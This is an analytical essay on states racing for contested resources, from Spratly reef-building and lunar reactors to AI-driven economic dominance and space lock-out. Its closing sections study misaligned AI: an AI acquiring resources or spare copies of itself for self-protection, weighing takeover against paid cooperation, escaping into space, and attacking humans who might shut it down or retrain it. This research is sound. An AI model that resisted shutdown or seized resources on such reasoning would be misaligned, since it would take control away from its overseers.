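China, Vietnam, the Philippines and others claim all or some of the Spratly Islands, a group of reefs in the South China Sea. Between 2013 and 2017, China created about 3,500 acres of land there by pumping sand onto reefs, and built runways and harbours on it. Vietnam, which holds more of the reefs but had built very little, began a large land-building programme in 2021. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a project of the Washington think tank CSIS, measures the new land from satellite images. The table combines AMTI's figures from *Vietnam Ramps Up Spratly Island Dredging*, *Scaling Up*, *Antelope Reef Could Now Be the Largest Island* and *Keeping Score*.

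| Acres of artificial land | Vietnam, Spratlys | China, Spratlys | China, Antelope Reef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 750 | About 3,500 | Very little |
| March 2025 | 2,236 | About 3,500 | Very little |
| May 2026 | 2,771 | About 3,500 | About 1,490 |

Vietnam had good reason to fear China. China took the western Paracels, an island group north of the Spratlys, from South Vietnamese forces in 1974, and its navy killed 64 Vietnamese at a Spratly reef in 1988. Vietnam also built after China did, and on reefs it already occupied. It therefore took no reefs from other claimants, though its building destroyed about 4,120 acres of reef. In the example of the two settlements, this is like the westerners strengthening posts they already had in a valley that both sides claim, after the easterners had built much larger ones.

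The new land has added some security. CSIS's *The Ripple Effects of Vietnam's Island-Building in the South China Sea* says that Vietnamese ships can now stay out longer, and that there is room for rockets, coastal guns and radar where a dozen people used to live on a concrete platform. Vietnam probably still could not hold the islands against a determined Chinese attack, but such an attack would be bloodier and more likely to spread. The harbours are less useful than they could be because Vietnam has far too few ships to match China's patrols. Harrison Prétat of AMTI told Radio Free Asia (*Satellite pics reveal Vietnamese construction boom in disputed Spratly chain*, 2026) that Hanoi probably hopes to deter China from interfering with fishing and with drilling for oil and gas. His colleague Greg Poling says China has mostly stopped trying to prevent the drilling because Vietnam has been willing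 to stand up to it at sea.

For several years China hardly reacted to Vietnam's island building. CSIS suggested that China saw no way to stop Vietnam without a serious risk of escalation, and did not want to push it towards the Philippines. Then in October 2025 China began dredging at Antelope Reef in the Paracels. Ray Powell, who monitors the area for the Stanford-based project Sealight, described this as China's answer to Vietnam in a BBC article carried by DredgeWire as *China Continues it Fast Pace of Island Building in South China Sea* (2026). If he is right, Vietnam's programme provoked a response that more than restored China's lead. Vietnam was catching up in early 2025, but now has about half as much artificial land as China.

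China may have other reasons for building on Antelope Reef. The reef is near Hainan, where China keeps submarines armed with nuclear missiles, and a base on the reef would help protect them. Analysts told Reuters that a runway could be ready by mid-2027 (*Chinese work gathering pace on Antelope Reef in South China Sea*, The Straits Times, 2026). China has not acknowledged a military purpose, and its state media speak of weather forecasting and research. AMTI expects Vietnam's work to change conditions in the sea more than Antelope Reef will, because China already had large bases and Vietnam did not. Acreage alone is therefore a poor measure of which country gained more.

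The Philippines is now extending a runway and building a coastguard base in the Spratlys too, although CSIS had expected it to hold back for now. But it has been clashing with Chinese ships for years, so it would probably have had reason to build regardless of what Vietnam did. The other South-East Asian claimants have said little about Vietnam's islands. According to CSIS, nobody expects Vietnam to use them to close the sea to shipping or to challenge its neighbours' fishing. The neighbours seem to regard Vietnam as moderate, at least for now, and they have more to lose from misjudging it than most outside observers do.

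### A reactor on the Moon

On 31 July 2025 Sean Duffy, then acting head of NASA, ordered the agency to speed up work on a nuclear reactor for the Moon. In the directive, reprinted in NASA Watch's *Let's Do Nukes on the Moon*, he wrote that China and Russia had announced at least three times since March 2024 that they would put a reactor there by the mid-2030s. He added that the first country to do so "could potentially declare a keep-out zone" that would hamper Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon.

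The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does not allow a state to own any part of the Moon. But as Scientific American points out, it also requires states to show "due regard" for each other's activities, and a state with a reactor there could use this to tell others to stay away. Some distance is sensible because a reactor gives off radiation, so a state that wanted to shut others out could ask for a larger zone than it needs and justify it as a safety measure.

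The best sites on the Moon are few. Some high ground near the south pole gets sunlight for most of the year and lies close to craters that hold ice. Both programmes want these places, which are small and hard to divide, so fear of a rival is more justified there than on most of the Moon.

Russia and China have a rival programme to put a reactor on the Moon, but it is not close to completion. According to the New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Superpowers Race to Put Nuclear Reactors On the Moon* (2026), NASA wants its reactor ready for launch by December 2030, while Russia aims to have one running by 2036 for its partnership with China. Adevărul's *Parteneriatul secret Moscova–Beijing grăbește NASA să ajungă prima pe Lună*, a Romanian summary of the same reporting, adds that few experts expect either side to meet its date. Nobody has a proven lander that could set down such a heavy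 load on rough ground. The United States flew its only space reactor in 1965 and has since spent over $20 billion on nuclear power in space without deploying another.

It is also unclear that China or Russia would declare a large zone. They have announced only a reactor, and the fear is about what they could do with it. An American reactor would give the United States the same opportunity. In the Artemis Accords of 2020, which China and Russia have not signed, the United States and its partners had already accepted the idea of temporary "safety zones" around their lunar work, with a duty to tell others about them. A Chinese planner could make Duffy's argument about the United States and have just as good a case for hurrying.

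Duffy's public remarks would help that planner. In August 2025 he said of the ice and sunlight near the pole, "We want to get there first and claim that for America" (quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *NASA, DOE solidify collaboration on a lunar surface reactor*). The directive presents an American reactor as protection against exclusion, but the remark sounds more like a plan to exclude others.

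The minimum power required of the reactor has fallen, which is consistent with a race. Duffy's directive asked for at least 100 kilowatts, which companies had told NASA was the minimum for long stays and for using lunar materials. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House (2026) asked for reactors of at least 20 kilowatts, with at least one design that could later grow to 100. By the companies' estimate, the first reactor would be too small for either purpose. It may still be a sensible first step, since engineers often build a small version before a large one. But a government that mainly wanted to be first would make the same choice, and in the race for unowned land described earlier, claimants also arrived before the land could be used profitably.

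So far, the American rush does not seem to have made the rival move faster. The rival's target date was the mid-2030s before the directive and is now 2036.

### How to tell fear from greed

Leaders who want land have good reason to say they fear a rival, so their speeches about a threat are weak evidence that fear motivated them. In 1931 Japanese officers blew up a section of their own railway near Mukden, blamed the Chinese, and presented the seizure of Manchuria as self-defence. In 1939 Germany staged a fake Polish attack on one of its radio stations, at Gleiwitz, the night before it invaded Poland. Most cases are less crude, and the leaders may half believe what they say.

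Private papers are better evidence of motive than public statements. Anderson and Robinson told their colleagues that the land was not valuable, though those colleagues would have been happy to hear that it was. But an official may play up a threat in an internal paper to get money for a project, and Duffy's internal directive may have been written partly for readers outside NASA. The evidence is stronger if people with different interests described the same fear before anyone had decided to take the land.

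How a state uses the land is another clue to its motive. Britain kept rivals out of northern Bechuanaland and otherwise left it largely alone for years, whereas Leopold's agents in the Congo forced people to collect rubber and ivory. Timing can also help. Vietnam waited until China had finished most of its own building in the Spratlys, which suggests Vietnam was responding to China, although a greedy state may also wait for an excuse.

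Offering a state safety without the land is the most revealing test of whether it wants the land out of fear or greed. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, students who had a shield mostly stopped striking, and the Greenland agreement offered a similar kind of protection. A frightened state may still refuse such an offer because it doubts that the agreement will last. This commitment problem is why the clause about Greenland's independence matters. If a deal covers the years in which the state expects to be weak or excluded, fear is a much weaker explanation for a continued demand for ownership.

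A similar offer would be possible on the Moon before anyone lands a reactor. The United States, China and Russia could agree on who may inspect a reactor and how large the zone around it may be, based on the radiation its design would emit. A government whose only motive was fear of being shut out would then have less reason to hurry. If a government wanted to shut others out, it would have to justify a larger zone to engineers who could check the figure.

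## Could advanced AI let one state or company outgrow the rest?

The easterners would have needed a generation to double their fields and their people, which would have given the westerners time to notice. Advanced AI might remove that delay. A rich country can build factories quickly, but it can't quickly produce more adults to work in them. If AI systems and robots could do nearly all the work that people do, a country could use its output to build more of them, and they would produce more output to use in the same way.

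*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economic models of how AI could affect growth. It finds that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed this up, but might not be enough by itself. So a country that leads in AI software but has few robots and factories may not be able to compound its lead.

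### Growth that speeds up

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that the leading country could outgrow all others without attacking anyone, though he calls the argument speculative. Davidson works at Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI.

Growth in recent history has been roughly exponential, which means that an economy grows by about the same percentage each year however large it becomes. If two countries both grow by 3% a year, their shares of the total never change. Davidson thinks that after AI automates most work, the percentage itself could rise as an economy gets bigger. In the simplest version, an economy with output Y grows at the rate kY, where k is a constant. If it starts at Y₀, its output after t years is

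Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

The table compares the two kinds of growth for economies that start at 60 and 40 and do not trade with or copy each other. In the last two columns, k is 0.0005, so the larger economy initially grows at 3% a year and the smaller at 2%.

| Year | Both grow 3% a year | Larger economy's share | Growth rises with output | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 and 40 | 60% |
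| 10 | 81 and 54 | 60% | 86 and 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 108 and 72 | 60% | 150 and 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 146 and 97 | 60% | 600 and 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 159 and 106 | 60% | 6,000 and 118 | 98% |

The larger economy outgrows the rest here because it is 17 years further along the same curve, not because it has better technology or policies. For the first 20 years, its share rises so slowly that a rival might not worry.

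The formula gives infinite output a few months after year 33, so it must fail before then. Growth would slow once technology reached its limits, and the smaller economy could start to catch up. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for a lead to become overwhelming before growth slowed. He considers this plausible, and thinks doubling times of weeks might eventually be possible. But he notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

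### What could hold the leader back

The first obstacle is that smaller economies can trade with each other. Suppose the largest economy has 40% of world output and two others have 30% each. The leader outgrows either of them alone, but if the two trade freely, they behave like one economy with 60%, and the leader falls behind. Davidson concludes that an actor needs more than half of world output and must be able to do without trade with the rest. The United States has about a quarter of world output alone and already has more than half together with its allies. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

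Giving up trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. The United States, for instance, would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts everyone's output to a third. A leader that produced more than half of the world's output would still do so, and if its economy doubled every year, its output would recover in about 19 months.

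Copying is a more serious obstacle, as Britain's history shows. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but the designs reached other countries anyway. By 1900 the United States had overtaken Britain in industrial output, and Germany did so shortly before the First World War. Davidson's recent example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese AI model whose developers drew on American training methods. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of any AI system they can use, and take apart any robot they can buy.

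Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. An American AI company could earn a lot by showing German workers how to build better robots in German factories, but those robots would then be in Germany, where they could build more. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that its companies badly wanted to make. Davidson is least sure about this part of the argument, and thinks a leader could outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop copying.

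A reader's comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* at the forum LessWrong argues that once AI systems do the research, no human needs to know the secrets, so spies have nobody to recruit. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a head start of years, or possibly months, could then outgrow everyone unless others attacked or embargoed it. This may be right about research secrets, but customers could still learn a robot's design by taking it apart. A small nation could refuse to sell its robots, but then it would have to find the metal and build the factories itself.

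Davidson also considers whether the members of a winning bloc would trust each other. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might prefer that nobody start the process. He thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

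Rivals can also infer something about the leader's type from the effort it makes to stop copying. A government that only wanted prosperity would have little reason to cut off friendly democracies at its own expense. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power in a coup might do it, and such a group would be greedy in the sense used here. He also thinks the United States and its allies might try to outgrow authoritarian countries for national security, and points to their export controls on AI chips as a beginning. The Chinese government would find it hard to tell whether such controls came from fear or from a wish to dominate.

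A single company would find it harder than a state to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson supposes that one gains a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by buying up most of the chips, and uses it to acquire $1 trillion of machines and buildings. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of them. If the monopoly lasted another nine months, the company's stock would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AI can do most work. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years, even if the rest of the world didn't grow. He has since become less sceptical that a company could do it, because AI might improve a great deal before the company started building. But its government could see the factories going up and would have strong security reasons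 to intervene.

### Racing for the solar system

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson argues that a country could use a temporary lead to claim much of the rest. If each country took a share of space in proportion to its economy, no country's share would grow, but a leader with 90% of world output could keep 90% for good, even after others caught up in technology. Siberia is a rough precedent. Russia began to conquer it in the 1580s with the help of firearms that the local peoples lacked, and still has its oil and gas even though Russia's rivals have long had equally good guns.

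One state or company could gain a lasting hold on resources at any of three stages. It might first take control of the Earth, through the most capable AI or through machines that copy themselves. If nobody did, someone might later control most of the Sun's energy with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. If that didn't happen either, the competition would move to other stars, which raises separate problems.

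Starting a Dyson swarm early could be an advantage because the first collectors would power the mining and manufacturing of more. Suppose the swarm grows 80-fold in four years, doubling about every seven and a half months. If it began with $500 million of equipment, a rival would then have to spend $40 billion to match it. A great power could afford that, since it is less than two years of NASA's budget, although building and launching so much at once would be difficult. After ten years at the same pace, matching the swarm would cost about $29 trillion, nearly a year of US economic output.

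There are good reasons to doubt that anyone would get the early start that looks decisive in these figures. A country able to run self-copying factories in space could presumably run them on Earth as well, and so could any rival with similar technology. All of them would already be growing as fast as they could, and none would go four years without growing. People use energy equal to only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so energy use could double perhaps a dozen times here, and the contest might be over before space mattered much.

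Building solar collectors in secret would also be hard. A builder might pass off the early work as ordinary asteroid mining, but most of the necessary machines don't exist yet, and developing them would take a programme at least as large as Apollo. The first owner might not be secure, because a rival could put its own collectors closer to the Sun and shade the older ones. If so, the Sun's energy is not defence-dominant, and taking it early is weaker insurance than it seems.

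### Shutting others out of space

A first mover would have a much larger advantage if it could stop others from following. One crude method is to fill low orbits with debris. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Fin Moorhouse estimates the expected number of destructive collisions, E, for a rocket on its way out. The rocket's chance of getting through is then e^(−E).

| Debris in low orbit | Expected collisions per launch | Chance of getting through |
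|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 0.0000005 | Almost 100% |
| After an accidental chain of collisions, on pessimistic assumptions | 0.25 | 78% |
| After someone releases 6,000 tons of fine debris, on pessimistic assumptions | 10 | About 1 in 22,000 |

The accidental case would make each successful launch roughly 28% more expensive. The deliberate case would make space practically inaccessible, and about 40 flights of Starship, the very large rocket SpaceX is developing, could carry the debris needed. But the calculation assumes that every fragment is the ideal size and every hit destroys the rocket. Moorhouse expects the real amount to be perhaps 10 to 1,000 times larger, and expects that thin layered shields like those on the International Space Station could protect rockets from many of the fragments.

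Anyone who used debris to block launches would wreck their own satellites, and would first need a self-sufficient base beyond Earth. Other countries would see the launches and could bomb the launch sites. In a LessWrong discussion of *Could space debris block access to outer space?*, Moorhouse wrote that the danger had come to seem much smaller than it first did, but that there might be better ways to block launches.

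In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) examine two ways a first mover could do this. In what they call soft lock-out, it occupies the best orbits with data centres or claims the best sites on the Moon. They estimate that this would add $49–73 billion to the cost of a comparable presence in space for a rival, or 5–7% of a build costing about $1 trillion. In hard lock-out, armed satellites destroy rivals' rockets as they take off. They estimate that such a system would cost $150–390 billion, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years, if it only had to cover today's launch sites.

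A state that feared only soft lock-out would have little reason to rush. If coming second costs 5–7% more, it isn't worth paying 20% more to come first. Hard lock-out could deprive a rival of everything it hoped to gain in space, but enforcing it by shooting down another great power's rockets would be an act of war.

The United States is already planning space-based interceptors for Golden Dome, its missile defence programme. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces the idea to Brilliant Pebbles, a plan from about 35 years ago that needed more satellites and launches than the rockets of the time could easily support. Rockets have improved since. SpaceX launched more than 80% of all the mass that reached orbit in 2025, according to Pethokoukis's *SpaceX and the economics of space* (2026). Fair Observer's *A Space Revolution Is Imminent* reports that Starship reached orbit and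 released 26 satellites on 28 September 2026. SpaceX aims to launch cargo on Starship for $100–500 per kilogram, compared with about $3,250 on its current Falcon 9.

Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses how Starship could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking American interceptors, blinding them with ground-based lasers, or striking American launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to shut others out but not to use them.

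A Chinese planner couldn't rely on that. A satellite that can destroy a nuclear missile just after launch can probably also destroy a rocket full of mining robots. This is Jervis's most awkward condition, in which preparations for defence and attack look alike. The interceptors might also weaken China's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack, which would give China a reason to act before the system was complete, even if it had no interest in asteroids.

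### Why a moderate state might race

Baliga and Sjöström's game shows how the fear of being outgrown could push moderate states into a race. Suppose a state loses 10 points by racing, through lower living standards and hurried safety tests. Racing alone earns back 1 point, and holding back while the other side races loses 100. The state should then race if it thinks its rival is more than 9% likely to race, and few governments could be sure enough of a rival's restraint to put the chance below that.

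A state could also lose far more than 10 by racing. If its leaders believed that hurried AI development might kill their own citizens, they could expect to lose more by racing than by being outgrown, and they would become firmly peaceful. In earlier examples, a few such states could stop fear from spreading if everyone knew they existed. But the danger restrains a state less once its rival is already racing, because an accident in the rival's laboratory could harm it even if it doesn't race. Evidence that racing is dangerous would therefore help most if both sides accepted it before either had started.

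Racing is also worthwhile only if it succeeds. In the growth table, the smaller economy could overtake the larger one in year 28 if it turned output into growth 60% more effectively, for instance by consuming less and building more factories. If the larger economy did the same, it would stay ahead, and people in both would have given up income without changing which economy was larger. For many moderate states, free trade with each other would be cheaper and more effective than racing, as it was for the two economies of 30 facing a leader with 40. The leader might see such a bloc as a threat, though, so the members would be wise to let the leader join.

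### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

States that don't know who will win have a good reason to agree on shares in advance. Suppose two states are equally likely to win a race that leaves the winner with 98% of all resources and the loser with 2%. Suppose also that each state has moderate wants, so that four times the resources are only twice as valuable to it. The benefit is then the square root of the share. The race is worth

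0.5 × √0.98 + 0.5 × √0.02 = 0.57

An equal split is worth √0.5 = 0.71 to each state. Each would rather have a guaranteed 32% than race, even if racing cost nothing. Once one state knows it will win, it expects a value of 0.99, so it has no selfish reason to share.

Under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, a company that wanted to mine the deep seabed had to propose two areas of equal estimated value. An international authority would choose one to reserve for itself or for developing countries. The company didn't know which area it would get, so it had reason to divide them fairly. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of world output.

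The weakness is again the commitment problem. The United States never ratified the 1982 convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law. A state with 98% of the world's resources would be even harder to hold to a promise. Davidson suggests that AI might help countries make commitments they couldn't break, but nobody has yet shown how great powers could do this.

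It would be safer if each side kept something the other needed, which is more realistic while different countries lead in different things. Parrack and Davidson discuss a future in which China's industry grows faster on Earth while the United States leads in space, and how this could shape a grand bargain between them. Both countries would have something to offer and something to fear, but they would have to strike the bargain before either lead grew large enough to make the other irrelevant.

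### Threatening to sabotage a leader

States could also try to prevent anyone from getting that far ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers will sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A threatened state could start with spying and quiet interference in the training of AI models, go on to cyberattacks on power stations and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. If every state knows this, the threat should deter them all from trying to gain such a lead.

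The threat of sabotage is somewhat credible because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. A moderate state could also hold back from racing if it was confident that it could stop a rival in time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection, so that a dispute over AI is less likely to become a general war.

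But AI progress is harder to recognise than a nuclear launch, because it is gradual and much of it happens in software that satellites can't photograph. A state could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Sabotage may also only delay a rival, since a country can repair its data centres, or spread them out and bury them. And a government with nuclear weapons might reasonably doubt that a rival would bomb its territory to stop an AI project.

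Sabotage also becomes harder the longer the smaller state waits. In the growth table, it would at first have to destroy a third of the larger economy's productive capacity to bring the two level. By year 10 the share rises to 42%, and by year 30 to 83%. A state that relies on sabotage will therefore be tempted to attack early, when the evidence that the leader is dangerous is weakest. Inspectors inside the data centres could improve that evidence, but they could also reveal that one side was further ahead than anyone had thought. In Abbink and colleagues' experiment, the players who could see a small lead struck most often.

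## Would AI systems themselves take resources for defence?

An AI system that pursued its own goals, rather than serving as a tool of states or companies, could face the same choice as the westerners. Even if it wanted very little, it might fear that people or other AI systems would overpower it. The resources it could take, like the empty valley in the westerners' case, could be computer chips, electricity, money, or machines on which to keep spare copies of itself.

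### Two reasons to want more

People often confuse two arguments for expecting such a system to take resources. The first, called instrumental convergence, is that more resources help with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all try to acquire them. A system that proves theorems and one that designs bridges could both use more chips. The argument goes back to Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). If it is right, nearly every capable AI is a greedy type, since it would gain by taking more even if it were sure that nobody else would.

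Critics doubt that the first argument holds so generally. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow supposed that an AI's desires were picked at random and worked out which choices they would favour. He found a tendency to keep its desires unchanged and its options open, but no general tendency to acquire resources. Alex Turner, the lead author of a 2021 theorem that people often cite in support of the argument, has since warned that the theorem describes ideal decision-makers, not the systems that training produces. However, *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal published by Forethought, argues that training is likely to reinforce resource acquisition because many training tasks require it.

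The second argument applies even to an AI that wants little. An AI whose only goal is to keep one library's catalogue accurate for the next thousand years needs only a single server, but another AI might want that server's chips. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, the first argument is about μ, the gain from having the resource to oneself. For the library AI, μ is zero because it has no use for extra resources. It should still take more if the risk of another AI taking its chips is above c/d, where c is the loss from taking more and d is the loss from being left out. If c is 1 and losing its server would make d 50, the threshold is 2%. This AI would have a reason to expand even if Gallow is right about most AIs.

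The second argument has its own requirements. The AI must care about what happens after its current task, because a system that only wants to finish a translation has little to lose once it is done. The extra resources must also protect it. If they would stop only one attack in ten, the threshold in the example rises from 2% to 20%. Finally, some system or group of people must be a real threat for the fear to begin. A few greedy systems may be enough, even if instrumental convergence is false of all the others.

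### Paying an AI not to gamble

*Risk-Averse AIs* is about misaligned AIs, which have goals their developers did not intend. Such an AI might try to take over the world because it has nothing to lose. If it reveals its goals, its developers will retrain it or shut it down. They could offer it resources in return for cooperating, but an AI that valued every extra unit of resources equally and had a 50% chance of a successful takeover would want more than half the universe to cooperate.

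The proposal is to train AIs so that extra resources matter less and less to them. Such an AI would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. In the main example, the value it places on having w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This can never exceed 1, however large w becomes. Suppose again that a takeover has a 50% chance of success, and that a failure leaves the AI with nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it the x dollars they promised. It prefers to cooperate if

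0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This is true once x is above 100 × ln 51, or about $393, so an offer of $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, that is about 10 cents a day.

Developers would not have to get the AI's attitude to risk exactly right. If the 0.01 in the formula were 10,000 times smaller, the payment would rise to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which is still affordable if the AI does very valuable work. But too much caution would also be a problem, because an extremely cautious AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

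The proposal fails for an AI that is nearly certain its takeover would succeed. It also depends on an AI that learned caution from small bets staying cautious when it has a chance at world domination, which nobody can safely test. *Risk-Averse AIs* reports early experiments in which language models' caution carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to enormous hypothetical stakes.

### What a rival AI changes

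A rival AI would struggle to bribe such a system to switch sides. If the system thinks it has a 51% chance of getting $394 from people and at most a 50% chance of getting anything from the rival, it will stay with people even if the rival offers the whole universe. A rival that uses force is harder to deal with.

Suppose a rival has a chance q of later seizing whatever the AI has, and that a successful takeover by the AI would remove this danger. If the AI cooperates, its chance of receiving and keeping its pay is then 0.51 × (1 − q). No amount of money is worth more than 1 to the AI, so cooperation can be the better choice only if that chance is above 50%. If q is 2% or more, no payment is large enough.

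| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Chance that people pay | Risk from a rival above which no payment works |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 2% |
| 50% | 90% | 44% |
| 10% | 51% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 89% |

Fear of a rival can therefore restore an AI's motive to take over, but much less easily if the AI trusts that it will be paid and doubts that a takeover would succeed. Making payments more reliable and takeovers harder would help more than increasing the payments.

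The timing of the payment matters too. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that fears some catastrophe and could rule it out by taking over. The AI will often still cooperate, because it cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing one. Its choice then depends on how likely it is to have received and spent its pay if the catastrophe happens. An AI that wants paperclips can make some today, and no later conqueror can undo that. But the library AI cannot pay now for the catalogue to be accurate in 2900, and a conqueror would probably empty its account before then.

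A further difficulty is that cautious people buy insurance. Suppose the AI has $394 and faces a 5% chance of losing all of it, an average loss of about $20. An AI that valued every dollar equally would pay up to $20 to remove the risk. With the formula above, the cautious AI would pay up to $126. Training an AI to dislike gambles should make it less willing to attempt a takeover, but more willing to pay for protection, such as a few extra servers in a safe place. Developers could reduce that temptation by protecting the AI themselves, for instance by promising to restore its money and files after an attack. Most of the students who had a shield stopped striking, and an AI that already had good insurance would similarly have less reason to arrange its own.

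### Copying a rival's growth

A modest AI, or a modest human population, might also keep itself safe by growing only as fast as its rivals. This relies on what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that any strategy an AI with unwanted goals could use to gain influence over the long-term future is also available to a group of humans with similar resources.

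Suppose such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups with 1% each. If the AI finds a way to make its holdings a thousand times larger, each group can use the same method, and the AI and each group will still have 1%. The humans do not have to know yet what they want the resources for, as long as they gain resources they can later use for anything. In practice, they might not have to copy the AI, because a majority that large could stop it.

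This policy is more restrained than Hobbes's advice to master everyone who might become a danger, because people following it only match growth they can see. But one greedy actor can still lead many others to expand. The policy also has several weaknesses, and Christiano himself treated it as a useful approximation rather than a truth.

The most important condition is that people must be able to build AIs that pursue human goals. If they can build only AIs that pursue paperclip production, building a very capable one will lead to more paperclips but turn out badly for people. People may also be unable to copy a strategy they can see, just as a chess player can notice that a computer is taking better positions without knowing how to do the same.

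Another weakness is that people want things besides future influence. If an AI with 1% of resources invests all of it, and humans invest only a tenth of their 99%, the AI's 1% competes with 9.9%, and it could end up with about 9% of the total. Humans also need food, clean air and protection from disease. An AI that needs none of these can threaten to release a plague, and people cannot make the same threat in return. A majority also cannot easily copy a minority that threatens to destroy everything unless it receives half.

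### Values that lose by holding back

In the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether some values would lose even if everyone could build AIs that faithfully served them. He separates this from ordinary races, in which all sides would prefer to slow down. For example, two civilisations might each burn whole galaxies rushing to claim more. If each wants to use the galaxies for something, both would gain from agreeing to go slower, though the agreement might be hard to enforce.

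Such an agreement is worthless to the purest greedy type, which he calls a locust. A locust wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake, and would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Agents that want to live in the galaxy, or even turn it into paperclips, can match its speed only by destroying what they came for. The locust also has no interest in limiting weapons, because it enjoys building them.

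Less extreme values can put an AI at a disadvantage in the same way. An AI that refuses to lie, or that stops to consider whether its plans cause suffering, may fall behind one without those scruples. Even a small advantage could matter if each gain makes the next one easier.

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require someone to stop locusts from arising or growing strong. That might mean banning the creation of certain AIs, or limiting growth, reproduction and settlement in space. He finds these powers frightening because whoever held them could become a tyrant or stop all change. They could also lead to preventive war, since someone would have to decide which weak newcomers will become dangerous.

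How urgent this is depends partly on whether defence has the advantage in space. A reader who commented on the talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that it does, and so expected unrestrained locusts to destroy about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence. A defensive advantage would also protect only what people already hold, so anything unclaimed would still go to whoever arrived first. The same reader worried that a race to launch probes would favour those who reflect least.

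### How much would a defensive AI need?

Matching a rival's growth works only if the defenders are free to expand wherever the rival does. The forum post *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* begins with a scenario in which people build AIs to defend the Earth, but the companies, armies or governments in charge never tell them to settle space. A hostile AI escapes into space and uses the material there to build a laser with a beam wider than the Earth, or to steer a large asteroid towards the planet. Defenders that had stayed on Earth could not stop the attack or recover from it.

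The post draws a general rule from this. If resources can be turned into a decisive weapon, the defenders must control enough of them to defeat any weapon that someone could build from the rest. The same would apply to scientific discoveries that could lead to weapons. The rule might require garrisoning the moon against Mars, which Lord Salisbury joked that soldiers would want to do.

The table uses the contest function to estimate roughly what share of all reachable resources the defenders would need for a 99% chance of beating an attacker who had everything else.

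| What a unit of resources is worth to the defender | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as to the attacker | 99% | 91% | 76% |
| 10 times as much | 91% | 50% | 24% |
| 100 times as much | 50% | 9% | 3% |

In the top row of the table, each defensive AI would need at least three quarters of all resources to be safe, so two that did not trust each other could not both be safe. Following the rule would then create the race it was meant to guard against. In the bottom right-hand cell, thirty such AIs could be safe at once.

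A reader of the post replied that defence probably has a large advantage here, because tiny pieces of debris can destroy a satellite and a very wide, thin laser would be just as fragile. An AI on Earth could wreck it with a projectile that cost far less than the laser. The post's author largely agreed but thought the rule would still hold, since the hostile AI could move further out and gather more material.

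That answer is logically right, because the rule only specifies "enough". But if large weapons are easy to break, a few telescopes and interceptors may be enough, which would remove the case for occupying the solar system. Watching the rockets that leave the Earth is also much easier than occupying everywhere they might go. The author also takes the argument as a reason to consider pausing AI development, which would leave no hostile AI to escape.

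### Humans and AIs with reason to strike first

The danger to a modest AI could also come from its owners. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models humans and AIs as two players who can either attack or hold back. The AIs in the model have roughly human ability, and could do great harm but could not be sure of winning. An attack by humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it to have other goals.

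| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs hold back | 0, 5,000 | V, V |

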